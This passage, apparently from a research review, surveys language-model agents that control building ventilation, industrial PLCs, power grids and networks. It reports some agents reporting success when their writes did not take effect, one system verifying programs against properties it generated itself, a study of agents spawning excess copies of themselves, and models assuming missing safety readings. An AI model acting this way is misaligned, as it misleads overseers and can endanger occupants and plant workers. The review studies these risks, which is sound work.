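GPT-5 saved the most electricity, 6.8–7.4% across three runs, with no training on this building. But it brought in 7.8% less outdoor air than the rules did, and carbon dioxide, a common indicator of ventilation, was above the limit for longer. The reinforcement-learning controller saved less electricity but improved on the rules in every column.

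GPT-5's ventilation result is less severe than it appears from the percentages. It exceeded the limit for about 10 of 200 zone-hours, compared with about 5 under the rules, but its average excess was only about 5 ppm, compared with 23 ppm under the rules.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of the difference. In early runs, when the prompt gave only a target of 1,000 ppm, GPT-5 kept CO₂ near 900 ppm. Shioda and colleagues then added an upper limit of 1,050 ppm. They did not isolate its effect, but the added limit may have reduced how much fresh air people would have received.

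The small open model gpt-oss-20b did worse than the rules on every measure in the table, and 52 hours of further training did not help. This matters to owners who want to keep building data on site, because they would need a model small enough to run locally. Both language models date from August 2025, so newer ones may do better.

*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of weather by simulating a five-zone office in Chicago, New York and Arizona for one week in January and one in June. Every 15 minutes, an OpenAI model chose heating and cooling setpoints for each zone. Its prompt included the building's recent history and a description of which sensors and equipment served each zone. The model returned an invalid setting less than 0.1% of the time, and simple rules took over when it did.

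*ThermoLLM* ranked first in all six cases on a score that weighted energy and comfort equally, ahead of fixed rules, reinforcement learning, a predictive controller and another language-model system, DARLIN. Its results on comfort alone were more mixed. In Chicago in January, people would have been uncomfortable in 5.4% of the occupied samples, compared with 62.0% under the fixed rules. In June, however, the fixed rules had fewer comfort violations in all three cities.

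Repeated runs also showed that consistency depends on the system around the model. Over five runs of the June week in Arizona, *ThermoLLM* used an average of 305 kWh, with a standard deviation of 0.27 kWh. DARLIN used the same model but averaged 335 kWh, with a standard deviation of 36 kWh.

### Few systems have left the simulator

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and judged none of them ready for industry to adopt. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation, and the only two with a live trial both describe the Yokohama office. One study of a hospital's chillers was presented as a field study but tested its controller in a simulator, where the controller beat an expert's settings by 1.9%.

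The review found no language model with unsupervised control over high-risk functions such as emergency ventilation. Neubauer and colleagues recommend that models advise and that a conventional controller based on the building's physics make the decision.

Some vendors already offer more autonomy. ProptechOS's *What is agentic building operations?*, a marketing page, describes agents that change setpoints and override schedules within permissions that operators define. That description could also fit a reinforcement-learning controller or a set of fixed rules, so it is weak evidence that language models are choosing setpoints in commercial buildings.

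Many buildings also lack the equipment an agent would need. According to NIST, 60% of US commercial buildings larger than 4,600 m² have a building automation system, but only 13% of smaller ones do.

The distinction between language models and other machine learning is especially important in data centres. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark based on the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, includes examples in which a reinforcement-learning controller sets the cooling and a language model only explains the controller's choices, so a poor explanation does not itself change the cooling. One explanation correctly stated that a branch of the system was receiving little coolant because its servers produced little heat. Others covered only the valve for the hottest branch.

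### How commands compete in BACnet

An agent with write access usually shares control of the equipment with other programs and people. The OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the example of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician that all control the same object. BACnet, a common communication standard for building equipment, resolves conflicts between their commands with a priority array.

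Each value that accepts prioritised commands, such as the position of a damper, has 16 slots, one for each priority level. Level 1 is for manual life-safety commands and level 2 for automatic ones. Commands that don't specify a level go to level 16, the lowest. The controller uses the value in the highest-priority slot that is not empty, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains. A program releases its command by writing NULL, an empty value, to its slot. If every slot is empty, the controller uses a preset default.

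Suppose a building's owner gives the fire alarm system level 2, the agent level 12 and the ordinary schedule level 16. All three can command the same air damper.

| Event | Level 2: fire alarm | Level 12: agent | Level 16: schedule | Damper command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The schedule sets 30% | empty | empty | 30% | 30% |
| The agent asks for more air | empty | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| The fire alarm system closes the damper | 0% | 50% | 30% | 0% |
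| The agent asks for still more air | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| The fire alarm system releases its command | empty | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| The agent releases its command | empty | empty | 30% | 30% |

In the fourth row, the controller accepts the agent's command but the damper does not move. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (2026) reports a similar case on a lighting testbed. A write at level 8 returned "Property was updated" even though a command at level 2 was active. An agent should therefore check the value in effect, and preferably a sensor reading, before it reports success.

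In the fifth row, the agent's 70% command takes effect as soon as the alarm clears, even if the agent wrote it hours ago for a crowded room that is now empty. An agent that crashes can also leave an old command behind. In Du and Chan's design, keeping the last value helps a process through a brief failure, but that value may no longer be suitable after a long one.

Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that each slot in the array holds only one value, so two programs that use the same level overwrite each other's commands. Some values have no priority array, and a new command to them replaces the old one. The sender chooses each command's priority level, so an agent with broad access could use level 1. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes software that restricts each user to certain levels, and an agent's account needs a similar restriction. Even then,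 the array only determines which command takes effect, so an unsuitable setpoint from the agent will apply unless someone else has issued a higher-priority command.

### Harms that averages hide

Energy and comfort results are usually averages over many rooms and hours, which can hide serious problems in one place. In Arizona in June, *ThermoLLM* had a comfort violation rate of 9.65%. If people used the five zones equally, every zone could have been uncomfortable for about a tenth of the time, or only one zone for nearly half of it. The rate also counts a slightly warm room the same as a dangerously hot one. Bhatt and colleagues allow cooling setpoints of up to 30°C, so their validity check would not stop an agent from letting an occupied room overheat.

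Missing feedback can cause a similar problem. In Yokohama, the version of the system without the floor map could switch off a unit while people were present if nobody had voted. People who are too ill to vote, or who don't know how, may be the most at risk from the cold.

Poor ventilation is even easier to miss because people may not notice rising CO₂. The Yokohama workers voted only on temperature, so an agent that relied on their votes could reduce ventilation without receiving any complaints.

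A comfort score may not capture the risk of frozen pipes. Bhatt and colleagues count discomfort only when a zone is occupied, so turning down the heating in an empty wing over a January weekend saves energy without worsening the score. Their minimum heating setpoint of 12°C would usually protect the pipes, but a pipe in an outside wall can be colder than a sensor in the middle of the room shows, and the minimum does not help if the heating has failed.

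The same problem is more urgent in a server hall. If one rack out of 100 runs 20°C too hot, the average temperature rises by only 0.2°C. A branch can safely receive little coolant while its servers are idle, then overheat when their workload jumps. Sawada and colleagues could change setpoints every two hours because an office's air, walls and furniture store a lot of heat. A server hall that loses cooling can overheat within minutes, so it needs local controllers and alarms that keep working if the agent fails.

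## Agents that command industrial equipment and power grids

A language model can affect a valve or motor in an industrial plant by writing a new value to a running controller, writing the controller's program, or choosing a recovery plan after a fault. A wrong value affects one setting until somebody corrects it, but an error in the program recurs in every scan and may be in the interlocks that should block dangerous commands. A wrong recovery plan comes when the plant is already in trouble and its operators have little time to check it.

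### Writing values to a running controller

The OPC UA communication standard gives programs a common way to access variables on PLCs from different manufacturers. A server on the PLC presents each variable as a node with an identifier and a data type. A program that connects to the server can read a node's value or, with the right permission, overwrite it.

*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to OPC UA so that operators can talk to a machine instead of searching through touchscreen menus. The model's prompt contains the address and login details of each machine and a dictionary of its variables. The model has three tools, which read a value, overwrite it, and adjust it by an amount or a percentage.

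If an operator asks for a 10% lower temperature, the model calls the adjustment tool with the node's identifier, the number −10 and the unit "percent". Ordinary code does the arithmetic and writes the new value. The model then receives the result and reports the change to the operator.

Hofmann and colleagues tested five models on a Siemens PLC with four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Each model received 50 commands that changed between one and four variables, and a command counted as correct only if every variable was right. GPT-5 mini got 49 right, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 each, and the open models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B got 45 each.

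The errors were simple. When an operator told GPT-5 to reduce the speed by 10, it raised the speed by 10 because it gave the adjustment tool 10 instead of −10. Qwen3-32B applied a requested increase of 20 twice. GPT-5 nano took "drop motorspeed 5" to mean that the speed should be 5. Wrong signs accounted for 9 of the 16 errors, so separate tools for raising and lowering a value would probably prevent many of them.

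Of the 15 commands that failed, 14 left a wrong value in the PLC. In the other case, GPT-5 mini asked the operator to confirm its interpretation. The scoring counted this as a failure too, although asking is much safer than setting a wrong speed.

Hofmann and colleagues then moved the system to a working machine, in which a robot arm sprays polymer onto bundles of wire. Operators could use their voices to change settings such as the spraying pressure or to start a whole sequence. To start a sequence, the model could write a phrase such as "Apply Coating" into a variable that the PLC interprets as a robot command. An 8-billion-parameter model, smaller than either open model in the test, chose the commands. Hofmann and colleagues report no error rate for this machine.

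Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) point out in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* that the design has no safety check between the model and the PLC. Hofmann and colleagues note that developers could add safety levels or human approval. The model can look up the minimum and maximum for each setting, but the design doesn't require it to. The PLC may still enforce its own limits and interlocks, but a value within its limits can be wrong in the circumstances, such as a higher speed while somebody is reaching into the machine. Taukoor and colleagues found that models cannot reliably judge such commands without information about the machine's current state.

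With this interface, the model acts only when a person gives a command. Xia describes event-driven agents, which instead respond to changes in the plant. A digital twin turns sensor readings and machine states into text and gives the model functions that operate the equipment. The model could, for example, start the next conveyor after receiving a message that a workpiece has arrived. The existing controllers stay in place beneath the model.

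This removes the operator's request, and with it a chance for a person to notice that something is wrong. The agent then depends heavily on the digital twin. If the twin shows a conveyor as empty when it is not, the model may choose a command that would be sensible only if the conveyor were empty. Xia lists this need for precise digital representations as a limitation, and still expects people to intervene in safety-critical conditions. The evidence for the approach comes from case studies and prototypes.

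### Writing the controller's program

Ten control engineers can spend more than a year on a mid-sized plant, according to *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025). They start from a control narrative, which describes in prose how the plant should behave and can run to more than 500 pages. They turn it into diagrams of connected function blocks. Each block is a tested piece of code that does a standard job, such as driving a valve or holding a temperature.

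Spec2Control, a system from the automation company ABB, uses a language model to draft these diagrams. One of its test narratives describes a plant that makes the fertiliser ammonium nitrate, where acid may flow into the reactor only while the reactor is between 20% and 90% full.

The work takes seven steps. Spec2Control chooses how to divide the narrative and extracts one section. It then gathers the context for that section, including the blocks it needs and the control strategy it describes. For this reactor, the strategy is to hold two inflows at a fixed ratio. Next, the model writes a simplified text version of the diagram. It creates the blocks, connects them, sets their parameters, and adds interlocks and alarms. Ordinary code converts the text into a diagram. An engineer opens the diagram in a programming tool, corrects and tests it, and loads it onto a controller.

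Koziolek and colleagues tested the drafting steps with GPT-5 on 65 sections from ten synthetic narratives. GPT-5 identified the right control strategy every time and made 98.6% of the strategies' connections correctly. It set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly and made up or missed a value in the other five.

These results are good, but the 98.6% excludes some of the logic that matters most for safety. It does not cover the extra Boolean logic that links blocks, including many interlocks, because engineers can write that logic in too many valid ways to compare automatically. Koziolek and colleagues also found that their simplified block library made some safety features hard to build, such as a permitted range like the reactor's 20–90%. In those cases, the model devised its own logic or left the feature out.

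They did not run the diagrams against simulated sensors and actuators. Their safety case rests on the tested blocks, the limits on what the model can do with them, and the simulation and acceptance tests plants already run before using new logic.

The paper estimates that Spec2Control saves 94–96% of engineers' time, but this excludes the time they spend checking that a diagram behaves correctly. It estimates that a typical diagram takes 86–128 minutes to draw by hand, a generated one takes about 5 minutes to fix, and either kind takes 43 minutes to check. Including the check reduces the saving to about 63–72%. Engineers may be tempted to skim diagrams that are nearly always right.

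Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) try to automate more of the checking in *Agents4PLC*. Their agents write programs in Structured Text, a text-based language for PLCs. Software then checks the code, partly through formal verification, which tests mathematically whether the program can ever break a stated property. If a check fails, the agents try again.

Newer models are much better than older ones at writing programs that control industrial equipment. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had models write programs for 100 tasks and ran each program against a simulated plant. GPT-4o succeeded in about 9% of the easy cases and GPT-5.5 in 84%.

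The simulated plant reveals errors that are hard to see in the code. Suppose a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes more slowly than usual, the lift rises without the workpiece. Kim and colleagues therefore ran each program under several conditions, such as different equipment speeds and starting positions, for a total of 473 cases. They recorded separately whether the program finished the task and whether it broke a safety rule, for example by operating equipment without a required interlock.

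GPT-5.5 did about as well on medium tasks as on easy ones, but it succeeded in only 24.5% of hard cases, in which independent jobs share equipment. Its programs broke safety rules in 65% of the hard cases that involved moving machinery into position and in 32% of those that involved handling materials. Among cases whose programs passed a basic check of format, inputs and outputs, 37% still ended in a failed task or a safety violation.

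GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each program, with no tools or feedback, so these figures probably understate what it could do with a good testing process. But adding a generation-and-checking process did not consistently help. Kim and colleagues adapted four published systems to use GPT-5.5 and compared them with GPT-5.5 alone:

- On hard positioning tasks, Agents4PLC succeeded in none of the cases, compared with 23% for GPT-5.5 alone.
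- *AutoPLC* (2024), which draws on a database of example programs, raised success on hard handling tasks from 29% to 31% and reduced safety violations from 34% to 25%.
- *SemaPLC* (2026), a newer system, lowered success on the same handling tasks to 10%, although it did better than GPT-5.5 alone on the medium ones.

One Agents4PLC failure shows why formal verification may miss a mistake. Agents4PLC generated a program that had to pass a workpiece to a receiver. The program waited for confirmation that the receiver had the piece before letting go, but the receiver could not confirm this until the program let go. Agents4PLC had also generated the properties the program was checked against, and they contained the same misunderstanding, so the program passed verification even though the handover never happened.

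This failure only stopped the work, but the same kind of shared misunderstanding could leave a dangerous action unblocked. It would therefore be safer for somebody else to write the properties. Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulated plants with measurements from physical equipment, and they used their own adaptations of the four systems, with limits on computing resources.

### Choosing a recovery plan after a fault

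When equipment fails, operators may face many alarms at once and still have to find a safe sequence of commands. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) divide this work among six agents. Normally, only the agents that plan the recovery and choose the commands use a language model.

Suppose deposits build up on the heat-exchange surfaces of a chemical reactor, so that its cooling system removes less heat. The process would work as follows:

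1. **Detection.** Monitoring software compares measurements with their normal ranges and reports a fault.
2. **Planning.** A language model receives the fault and a map of the plant's operating states and the permitted moves between them. It chooses a state from which the plant can keep running.
3. **Action.** A language model proposes commands that would bring the plant to that state, such as new setpoints for temperature, liquid level and inflow.
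4. **Simulation.** A digital twin of the faulty plant runs the commands.
5. **Validation.** Fixed rules check the result against interlocks, operating limits and the time allowed for recovery.
6. **Reprompting.** If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again.
7. **Fallback.** If no acceptable plan emerges in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

In one simulated run, the cooling system was already near its maximum and the reactor had passed its normal temperature threshold. The accepted plan reduced the inflow of material, so the reactor produced less heat and became stable again at a lower rate of production.

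Vyas and colleagues tested the process on this reactor and on a simulation of a four-tank laboratory mixing plant. In the mixing plant, the model turned pumps and valves on or off. In the reactor, it changed setpoints and left the ordinary control loops to do the rest. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten.

| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
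| Mixing plant | Failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing plant | Weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing plant | Clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing plant | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing plant | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

The published totals for the mixing plant refer to 60 runs, but the results by fault add up to only 50.

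GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that its plan required, but it sometimes added one. When the main pump was weak, the planning agent would choose a suitable operating state, but the action agent would switch on the main pump anyway. Feedback fixed only 44% of the runs that needed correction for this fault, and none of GPT-4o-mini's runs with the stuck cooling valve. GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections for the stuck valve and then succeeded every time.

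The validator can therefore stop a bad plan, but a weak model may still fail to find a good one. Vyas and colleagues counted a run in the reactor test as failed whenever the fallback had to take over, so a failed run does not mean an accident. In a real plant, frequent fallbacks might reduce production, but this is much better than carrying out the rejected commands.

A recovery took between half a minute and a minute on average, which Vyas and colleagues consider acceptable for slow processes.

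The tests also gave the agents several advantages. The monitoring software told them which fault had occurred, which may be the hardest thing to work out in a real emergency. Vyas and colleagues assumed that the digital twin represented the plant well, and it can test a plan only against faults that engineers have already modelled. They did not compare the agents with conventional software. The mixing plant already had a map of its states and permitted moves, so an ordinary search program might have found the same recovery paths. Newer models would probably make fewer of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, but these other limits would remain.

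### Power-grid agents

A power grid has to keep the voltage at each connection point, called a bus, within a narrow range and the load on each line below the level that would overheat it. When a fault or high demand breaks these limits, control-room staff can redirect power with switches, change the output of generators and batteries, or cut the supply to some customers.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) gives these choices to a language model. One agent identifies the violations, and a planner proposes actions in a fixed order of preference, starting with switches, then batteries, then cuts to customers' supply. Another agent applies the plan to a simulated copy of the grid. A validator then checks whether the violations are gone and whether new ones have appeared. If the plan fails to improve the grid, the system restores the earlier copy and the planner tries again.

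Zhang and colleagues tried six models on standard test networks with up to 69 buses. Four cleared every violation in every scenario, including one with 29 violations at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash took less than six seconds on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, two of the smallest models, solved 63% and 44% of the scenarios.

A perfect score on this test is less impressive than it sounds, because a scenario counted as solved even if the agent cut customers' supply. The planner could also add a battery at any bus it chose, which a control room could not normally do during a fault. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the plans with those of optimal power flow, the established mathematical method for such problems. They describe Grid-Agent as an exploration, not a finished product, and note that transmission grids can have thousands of buses.

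GridDebugAgent, one of the systems in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), uses GPT-4o to switch lines, adjust generators and reduce demand on a simulated network, and calculates the resulting power flows after each change. In one example, it disconnects a line, finds that the voltage is too high at two buses, and lowers the generators' setpoints. This loop seems to be important, since a simpler version that prompted the model for a single repair cleared all the violations in at most 23% of cases in each of three sets of tests.

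Grid operators have begun with a more modest use. California's grid operator has piloted a tool that uses a language model to read outage reports. The tool could mislead control-room staff if it misread a report, but it does not need access to switches.

### Which systems can change real equipment

Most of these systems have changed only simulated equipment or produced drafts for engineers.

| System | Where it ran | What it could change |
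| --- | --- | --- |
| OPC UA interface (Hofmann and colleagues) | Test PLC and working spray-coating machine | Real settings and robot sequences, at an operator's command |
| Event-driven agents (Xia) | Case studies and prototypes | Equipment in prototype production systems |
| Spec2Control (Koziolek and colleagues) | Synthetic tests and ABB engineering projects | Draft programs, which engineers test and load |
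| Agents4PLC (Liu and colleagues) | Programming benchmarks | Draft programs |
| Fault-recovery agents (Vyas and colleagues) | Simulated mixing plant and reactor | Simulated pumps, valves and setpoints |
| Grid-Agent (Zhang and colleagues) | Simulated test networks | Simulated switches, batteries and customer demand |
| GridDebugAgent | Simulated test networks | Simulated lines, generators and customer demand |
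| California outage-report tool | Grid operator's pilot | Nothing directly; it supports staff |

The spray-coating machine is the clearest documented case of a language model with write access to working industrial equipment, but a person still starts each action. There appears to be no public account of a factory, water utility or grid operator that lets a language-model agent change live equipment on its own initiative.

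The closest example for water systems is ABB's use of Spec2Control in commercial projects that included a desalination plant and the water supply of an offshore station that converts electricity for transmission. Spec2Control drafted the control logic but did not operate the pumps.

As with networks, there may be unreported cases. Giving a model write access to a machine is technically easy. Hofmann and colleagues needed only three short tools, a list of variables and the machine's login details.

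## Why an agent issues a wrong or harmful command

Some of the wrong commands described so far were simple mistakes, such as a missing minus sign on a motor speed or a router rule that overwrote another. Newer models make fewer of these. But an agent can also issue a harmful command after understanding the request and reasoning well. It may not know the machine's state, or its readings may be out of date. Another controller may be working on the same equipment, or someone may have planted an instruction in the text the agent reads. A more capable model only partly solves these problems, because they start outside the model.

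### The same command in two machine states

Taukoor and colleagues give the example of the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" for a machine with a light curtain, a sensor that shines beams across an opening and detects when something interrupts them. The same command is safe when the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but unsafe when something, possibly somebody's arm, is blocking a beam and the machine must stand still.

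No rule that uses only the text can judge both cases correctly. The text is the same whether the curtain is clear or blocked, so a fixed rule gives the same answer, "allow" or "deny", both times. The right answers are opposite, so the rule is wrong once. Guessing at random does no better on average. If a rule answers "allow" with probability q, it is right with probability q when the curtain is clear and 1 − q when it is blocked, so the expected number of right answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2, whatever q is.

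The proof applies to every model, however capable, that must answer from the text alone. It does not apply to an agent that can reply "I don't know" and then read the sensor. Taukoor and colleagues present the proof as an application of a known limit on decisions with hidden information.

Taukoor and colleagues built 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door to see how models behave in practice. Each pair combines one command with two machine states that call for opposite answers. For example, "Switch the heater on" is safe when the tank is at 40°C and unsafe at 92°C. "Open inlet valve for filling" is safe when the tank is half full and unsafe when it is 96% full.

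Four small open models judged every case with the command alone, then with the plant's rules added, and then with the current machine values as well. Each model answered five times, and its most common answer counted. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 15, in which a model judged both cases correctly.

| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
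| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The three successes without machine state were luck, because the model received identical prompts for both cases and its answers varied between repeats. Adding the state improved three of the four models, but Llama 3.1 8B still denied nearly everything.

Given only the command, neither model could tell a clear curtain from a blocked one, but ordinary accuracy would have hidden this. Of the 50 cases in the full test, 33 were unsafe. Mistral Small denied every case and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed every case and scored 34%. Mistral Small scored higher only because most cases were unsafe, and a test with mostly safe cases would have reversed the order. A filter that refuses every command is useless to an operator, who would soon turn it off.

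Taukoor and colleagues also swapped the machine values within each pair to check that the models were responding to the values and not just to a longer prompt. After the swap, Mistral Small correctly reversed its answers in 14 pairs and Qwen in 11.

Rules without machine state still help a model catch a simpler error, a requested value outside the permitted range. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 such commands from the text alone and 32 with the rules. General-purpose safety filters are a poor substitute for rules or machine state. Llama Guard 3, a model that flags harmful text, flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that were harmless under normal conditions.

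The scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail, because the test had only 15 pairs, the researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, and the models are small and fairly old. The test was also easier than real work in one respect. Its machine values were complete, current and clearly named, while an agent in a real plant may have to pick the right value out of hundreds with cryptic labels. No command went to any equipment, real or simulated. A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules had defined the right answers, so this confirms only that the models had enough information.

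When models had the rules but not the machine state, some replies noted that values were missing and then assumed them. This is more worrying than the scores, because a person who assumes that the light curtain is clear can at least look at the machine, while these models could not.

The same gap affects agents that manage computing. *INFRAMIND* (2026), which presents a system for sharing work among several language models, tested an earlier system, MasRouter, while requests rose twentyfold. The share of work MasRouter sent to each of its five models changed by at most about one percentage point. A policy that accounted for load would have moved work away from the busy models.

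### Correct decisions from old readings

A sensor reading can become out of date before the agent's command arrives. Du and Chan treat the model's response time as a delay in the control loop. If the model takes τ seconds to answer, each setting it chooses suits the plant's state τ seconds before the setting takes effect.

Suppose an agent has to keep a tank 50% full, and the level has been steady at 60%. Every minute, the agent takes a reading and adds or drains exactly the amount that would bring the measured level to 50%. The table shows the true level, in percent, for readings of different ages.

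| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh readings | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One minute old | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Two minutes old | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 10 |

An agent that issues the right command for every reading it receives can still run a tank dry if those readings are old. With fresh readings, it corrects the level in one step. With readings a minute old, it drains the tank at minute 0, still sees 60% at minute 1, and drains it again. The level then swings between 40% and 60% forever. With readings two minutes old, the swings grow. At minute 11 the tank is nearly empty, but the agent's reading shows 80%, so it opens the drain and the tank runs dry.

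The size of the correction matters as much as the delay. Let e be the difference between the level and its target, g the share of that difference the agent tries to correct each minute, and d the age of the reading in minutes. Then

e(k+1) = e(k) − g × e(k−d)

The swings die away only if g, the fraction of the difference that the agent corrects each time, is positive and below a limit that depends on the age of the readings. The limit is 2 for fresh readings, 1 for readings a minute old, and about 0.62 for readings two minutes old. If the agent corrects half the difference each time, the swings die away in all three cases, though slowly in the last.

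Control engineers have good methods for choosing a safe correction when they know the maximum delay. A language model makes this harder because its delay varies. In *ASTREA* (2025), an experiment with temperature control for spacecraft, the model took from about 40 seconds to more than 8 minutes to respond, depending partly on the length of the prompt. A correction that is safe after 40 seconds may be unsafe after 8 minutes. The developers concluded that this model could not work inside the real-time loop. They had it adjust a parameter of a faster, learned controller, and in that role it reduced temperature violations, mostly in the first few hours.

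Choosing a more capable model can lengthen the delay. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) explains that a model's size affects both what it can do and how fast it can answer, and that the system cannot react faster than the model in its loop. The paper keeps a fast conventional controller beneath the model, as Du and Chan do, and has the model write a configuration only once per request.

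The harm from delayed readings depends on how quickly the process changes. *INFRAMIND* reports no loss of performance when its system received readings that were 1, 5 or 10 seconds old. The system met its deadlines for 55.0% of requests with fresh readings and for 56.6–57.8% with delayed ones. This isn't surprising, since requests took about six minutes on average and little changes in ten seconds. The same delay would be much riskier when controlling a power line close to overheating.

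An agent may also act twice because the effect of its first action is delayed. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of whether agents make excessive copies of themselves, includes a case in which an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B managed an overloaded service. The agent increased the service from one copy to two, but the measurements still looked bad. With extended reasoning on, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the new copy wasn't ready or the measurements were out of date, and the agent checked before acting again. With extended reasoning off, it went straight to five copies. Extra copies of a web service mostly waste money, but repeating a command too soon could be dangerous when an agent controls a chemical reactor's cooling.

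Some measurements lag behind the problem even when the agent receives them immediately. *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience* (2026) covers signalling storms, in which many devices try to connect to a mobile network at once. Connection attempts and retries rise first, and the queue of waiting requests grows only later. A fast controller also keeps the queue short, so an agent that relied on the queue could classify the network as healthy while a storm was building. The paper's agent, which never acts on the network directly, therefore relies on the early signs. It also receives its previous verdict with each new set of readings, so that a brief fluctuation does not make it declare the storm over and then declare it again seconds later.

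Besides delay, randomness in a model's output may cause swings. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (2026), a fine-tuned language model set the priorities for a scheduler that learns to allocate satellite capacity. One of the priorities jumped back and forth between about 0.005 and 0.5, and each jump largely forced the scheduler to start learning again. The scheduler delivered 192 Mbps on average, compared with 343 Mbps when simple rules set the priorities. The researchers attribute the jumps to randomness in how the model generates numbers, which persisted even at a setting meant to keep its output consistent.

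Keeping a conventional controller beneath the model limits all of these effects, but it is hard to say by how much because few designs come with a stability proof. Du and Chan call this lack of proofs the field's central open problem.

### Two controllers that undo each other's work

Two controllers can produce the same kind of swing even when their readings are up to date. For example, a mobile phone mast might have two transmitters, either of which can carry all the traffic at quiet times. A performance agent wakes the second transmitter whenever the first is more than 50% loaded, so that calls don't drop. An energy agent puts the second transmitter to sleep whenever both are less than 35% loaded, to save power.

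One evening, the traffic is 60% of one transmitter's capacity. The performance agent wakes a second transmitter, so each carries 30%. The energy agent detects that both are lightly loaded and puts one to sleep. The other returns to 60%, the performance agent wakes the second again, and the cycle repeats until the traffic changes. Phones keep switching between transmitters and some calls may drop, even though each agent is doing what its owner wanted.

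If the performance agent acts above a load H and the energy agent acts below a load L, the cycle occurs whenever total traffic is between H and 2L, which here is between 50% and 70%. Lowering L to 25% would eliminate this range, and an engineer who could see both rules would easily find that fix. A language-model agent may have no written threshold. It judges each situation separately and may judge the same one differently another time, so nobody can check in advance whether its decisions will conflict with another agent's.

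Researchers who work on Open RAN, an approach that lets operators run control apps from different vendors on one mobile network, have studied such conflicts closely. *ZODIAC* (2026) sets out the industry's three categories:

- In a direct conflict, two apps send different commands to the same setting. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) gives the example of two apps that both control transmit power.
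- In an indirect conflict, the apps control different settings that affect the same result. One app may tilt an antenna to improve coverage and thereby increase the dropped calls that another app is trying to reduce.
- In an implicit conflict, each app respects its own limits, but together they break a limit on the whole system that neither was checking.

BACnet's priority array, which decides whose command reaches a damper, resolves only conflicts between commands to the same device. It does nothing when one agent opens a damper to bring in cold fresh air and another turns up the heating to compensate. Both commands take effect, and the room stays at the right temperature while the building wastes energy all winter.

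A single supplier can resolve such conflicts when it designs its products. *xTRUCE* (2026) notes that different vendors design Open RAN apps separately, so the conflicts have to be resolved while the network is running. It predicts that the problem will remain as language models start to drive the apps, and adds that a model may also propose changes based on made-up information.

The worst recent example of harmful interaction involved conventional automation. In October 2025, a failure in Amazon's cloud disrupted many online services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program planned which network addresses to publish for DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. Three independent copies of a second program applied the plans. Before starting, each copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in force.

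One copy of the automation ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, its check was out of date, so it replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy had just finished applying the newest plan and was deleting obsolete ones. It deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and with it every address for the service in that region. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to fix it manually. Customers had trouble reaching the database for almost three hours.

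Later that morning, a problem arose in a different part of the system, the automatic health checks that AWS uses to take faulty equipment out of service. Because of a backlog, the checks started on new servers before their network settings had fully arrived. Healthy equipment failed one check and passed the next, so the system kept removing it and putting it back. This overloaded the checks, which led to more removals. Engineers ended the cycle by disabling the automatic removals, and AWS said it would limit how much capacity they can take away.

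The AWS programs did simple, well-defined jobs, and their designers worked for one company. Agents from several vendors, with broader jobs and less predictable behaviour, seem unlikely to do better without some coordination. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), written by a Cisco executive, makes this case. Its scenarios are hypothetical and Cisco has products to sell, but it points out that an agent, unlike a fixed rule, must decide whether an unexpected change was a mistake or another agent's deliberate choice. If the agent assumes it was a mistake and reverses it, the other agent may treat the reversal as a mistake and undo it.

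### Instructions planted in the data

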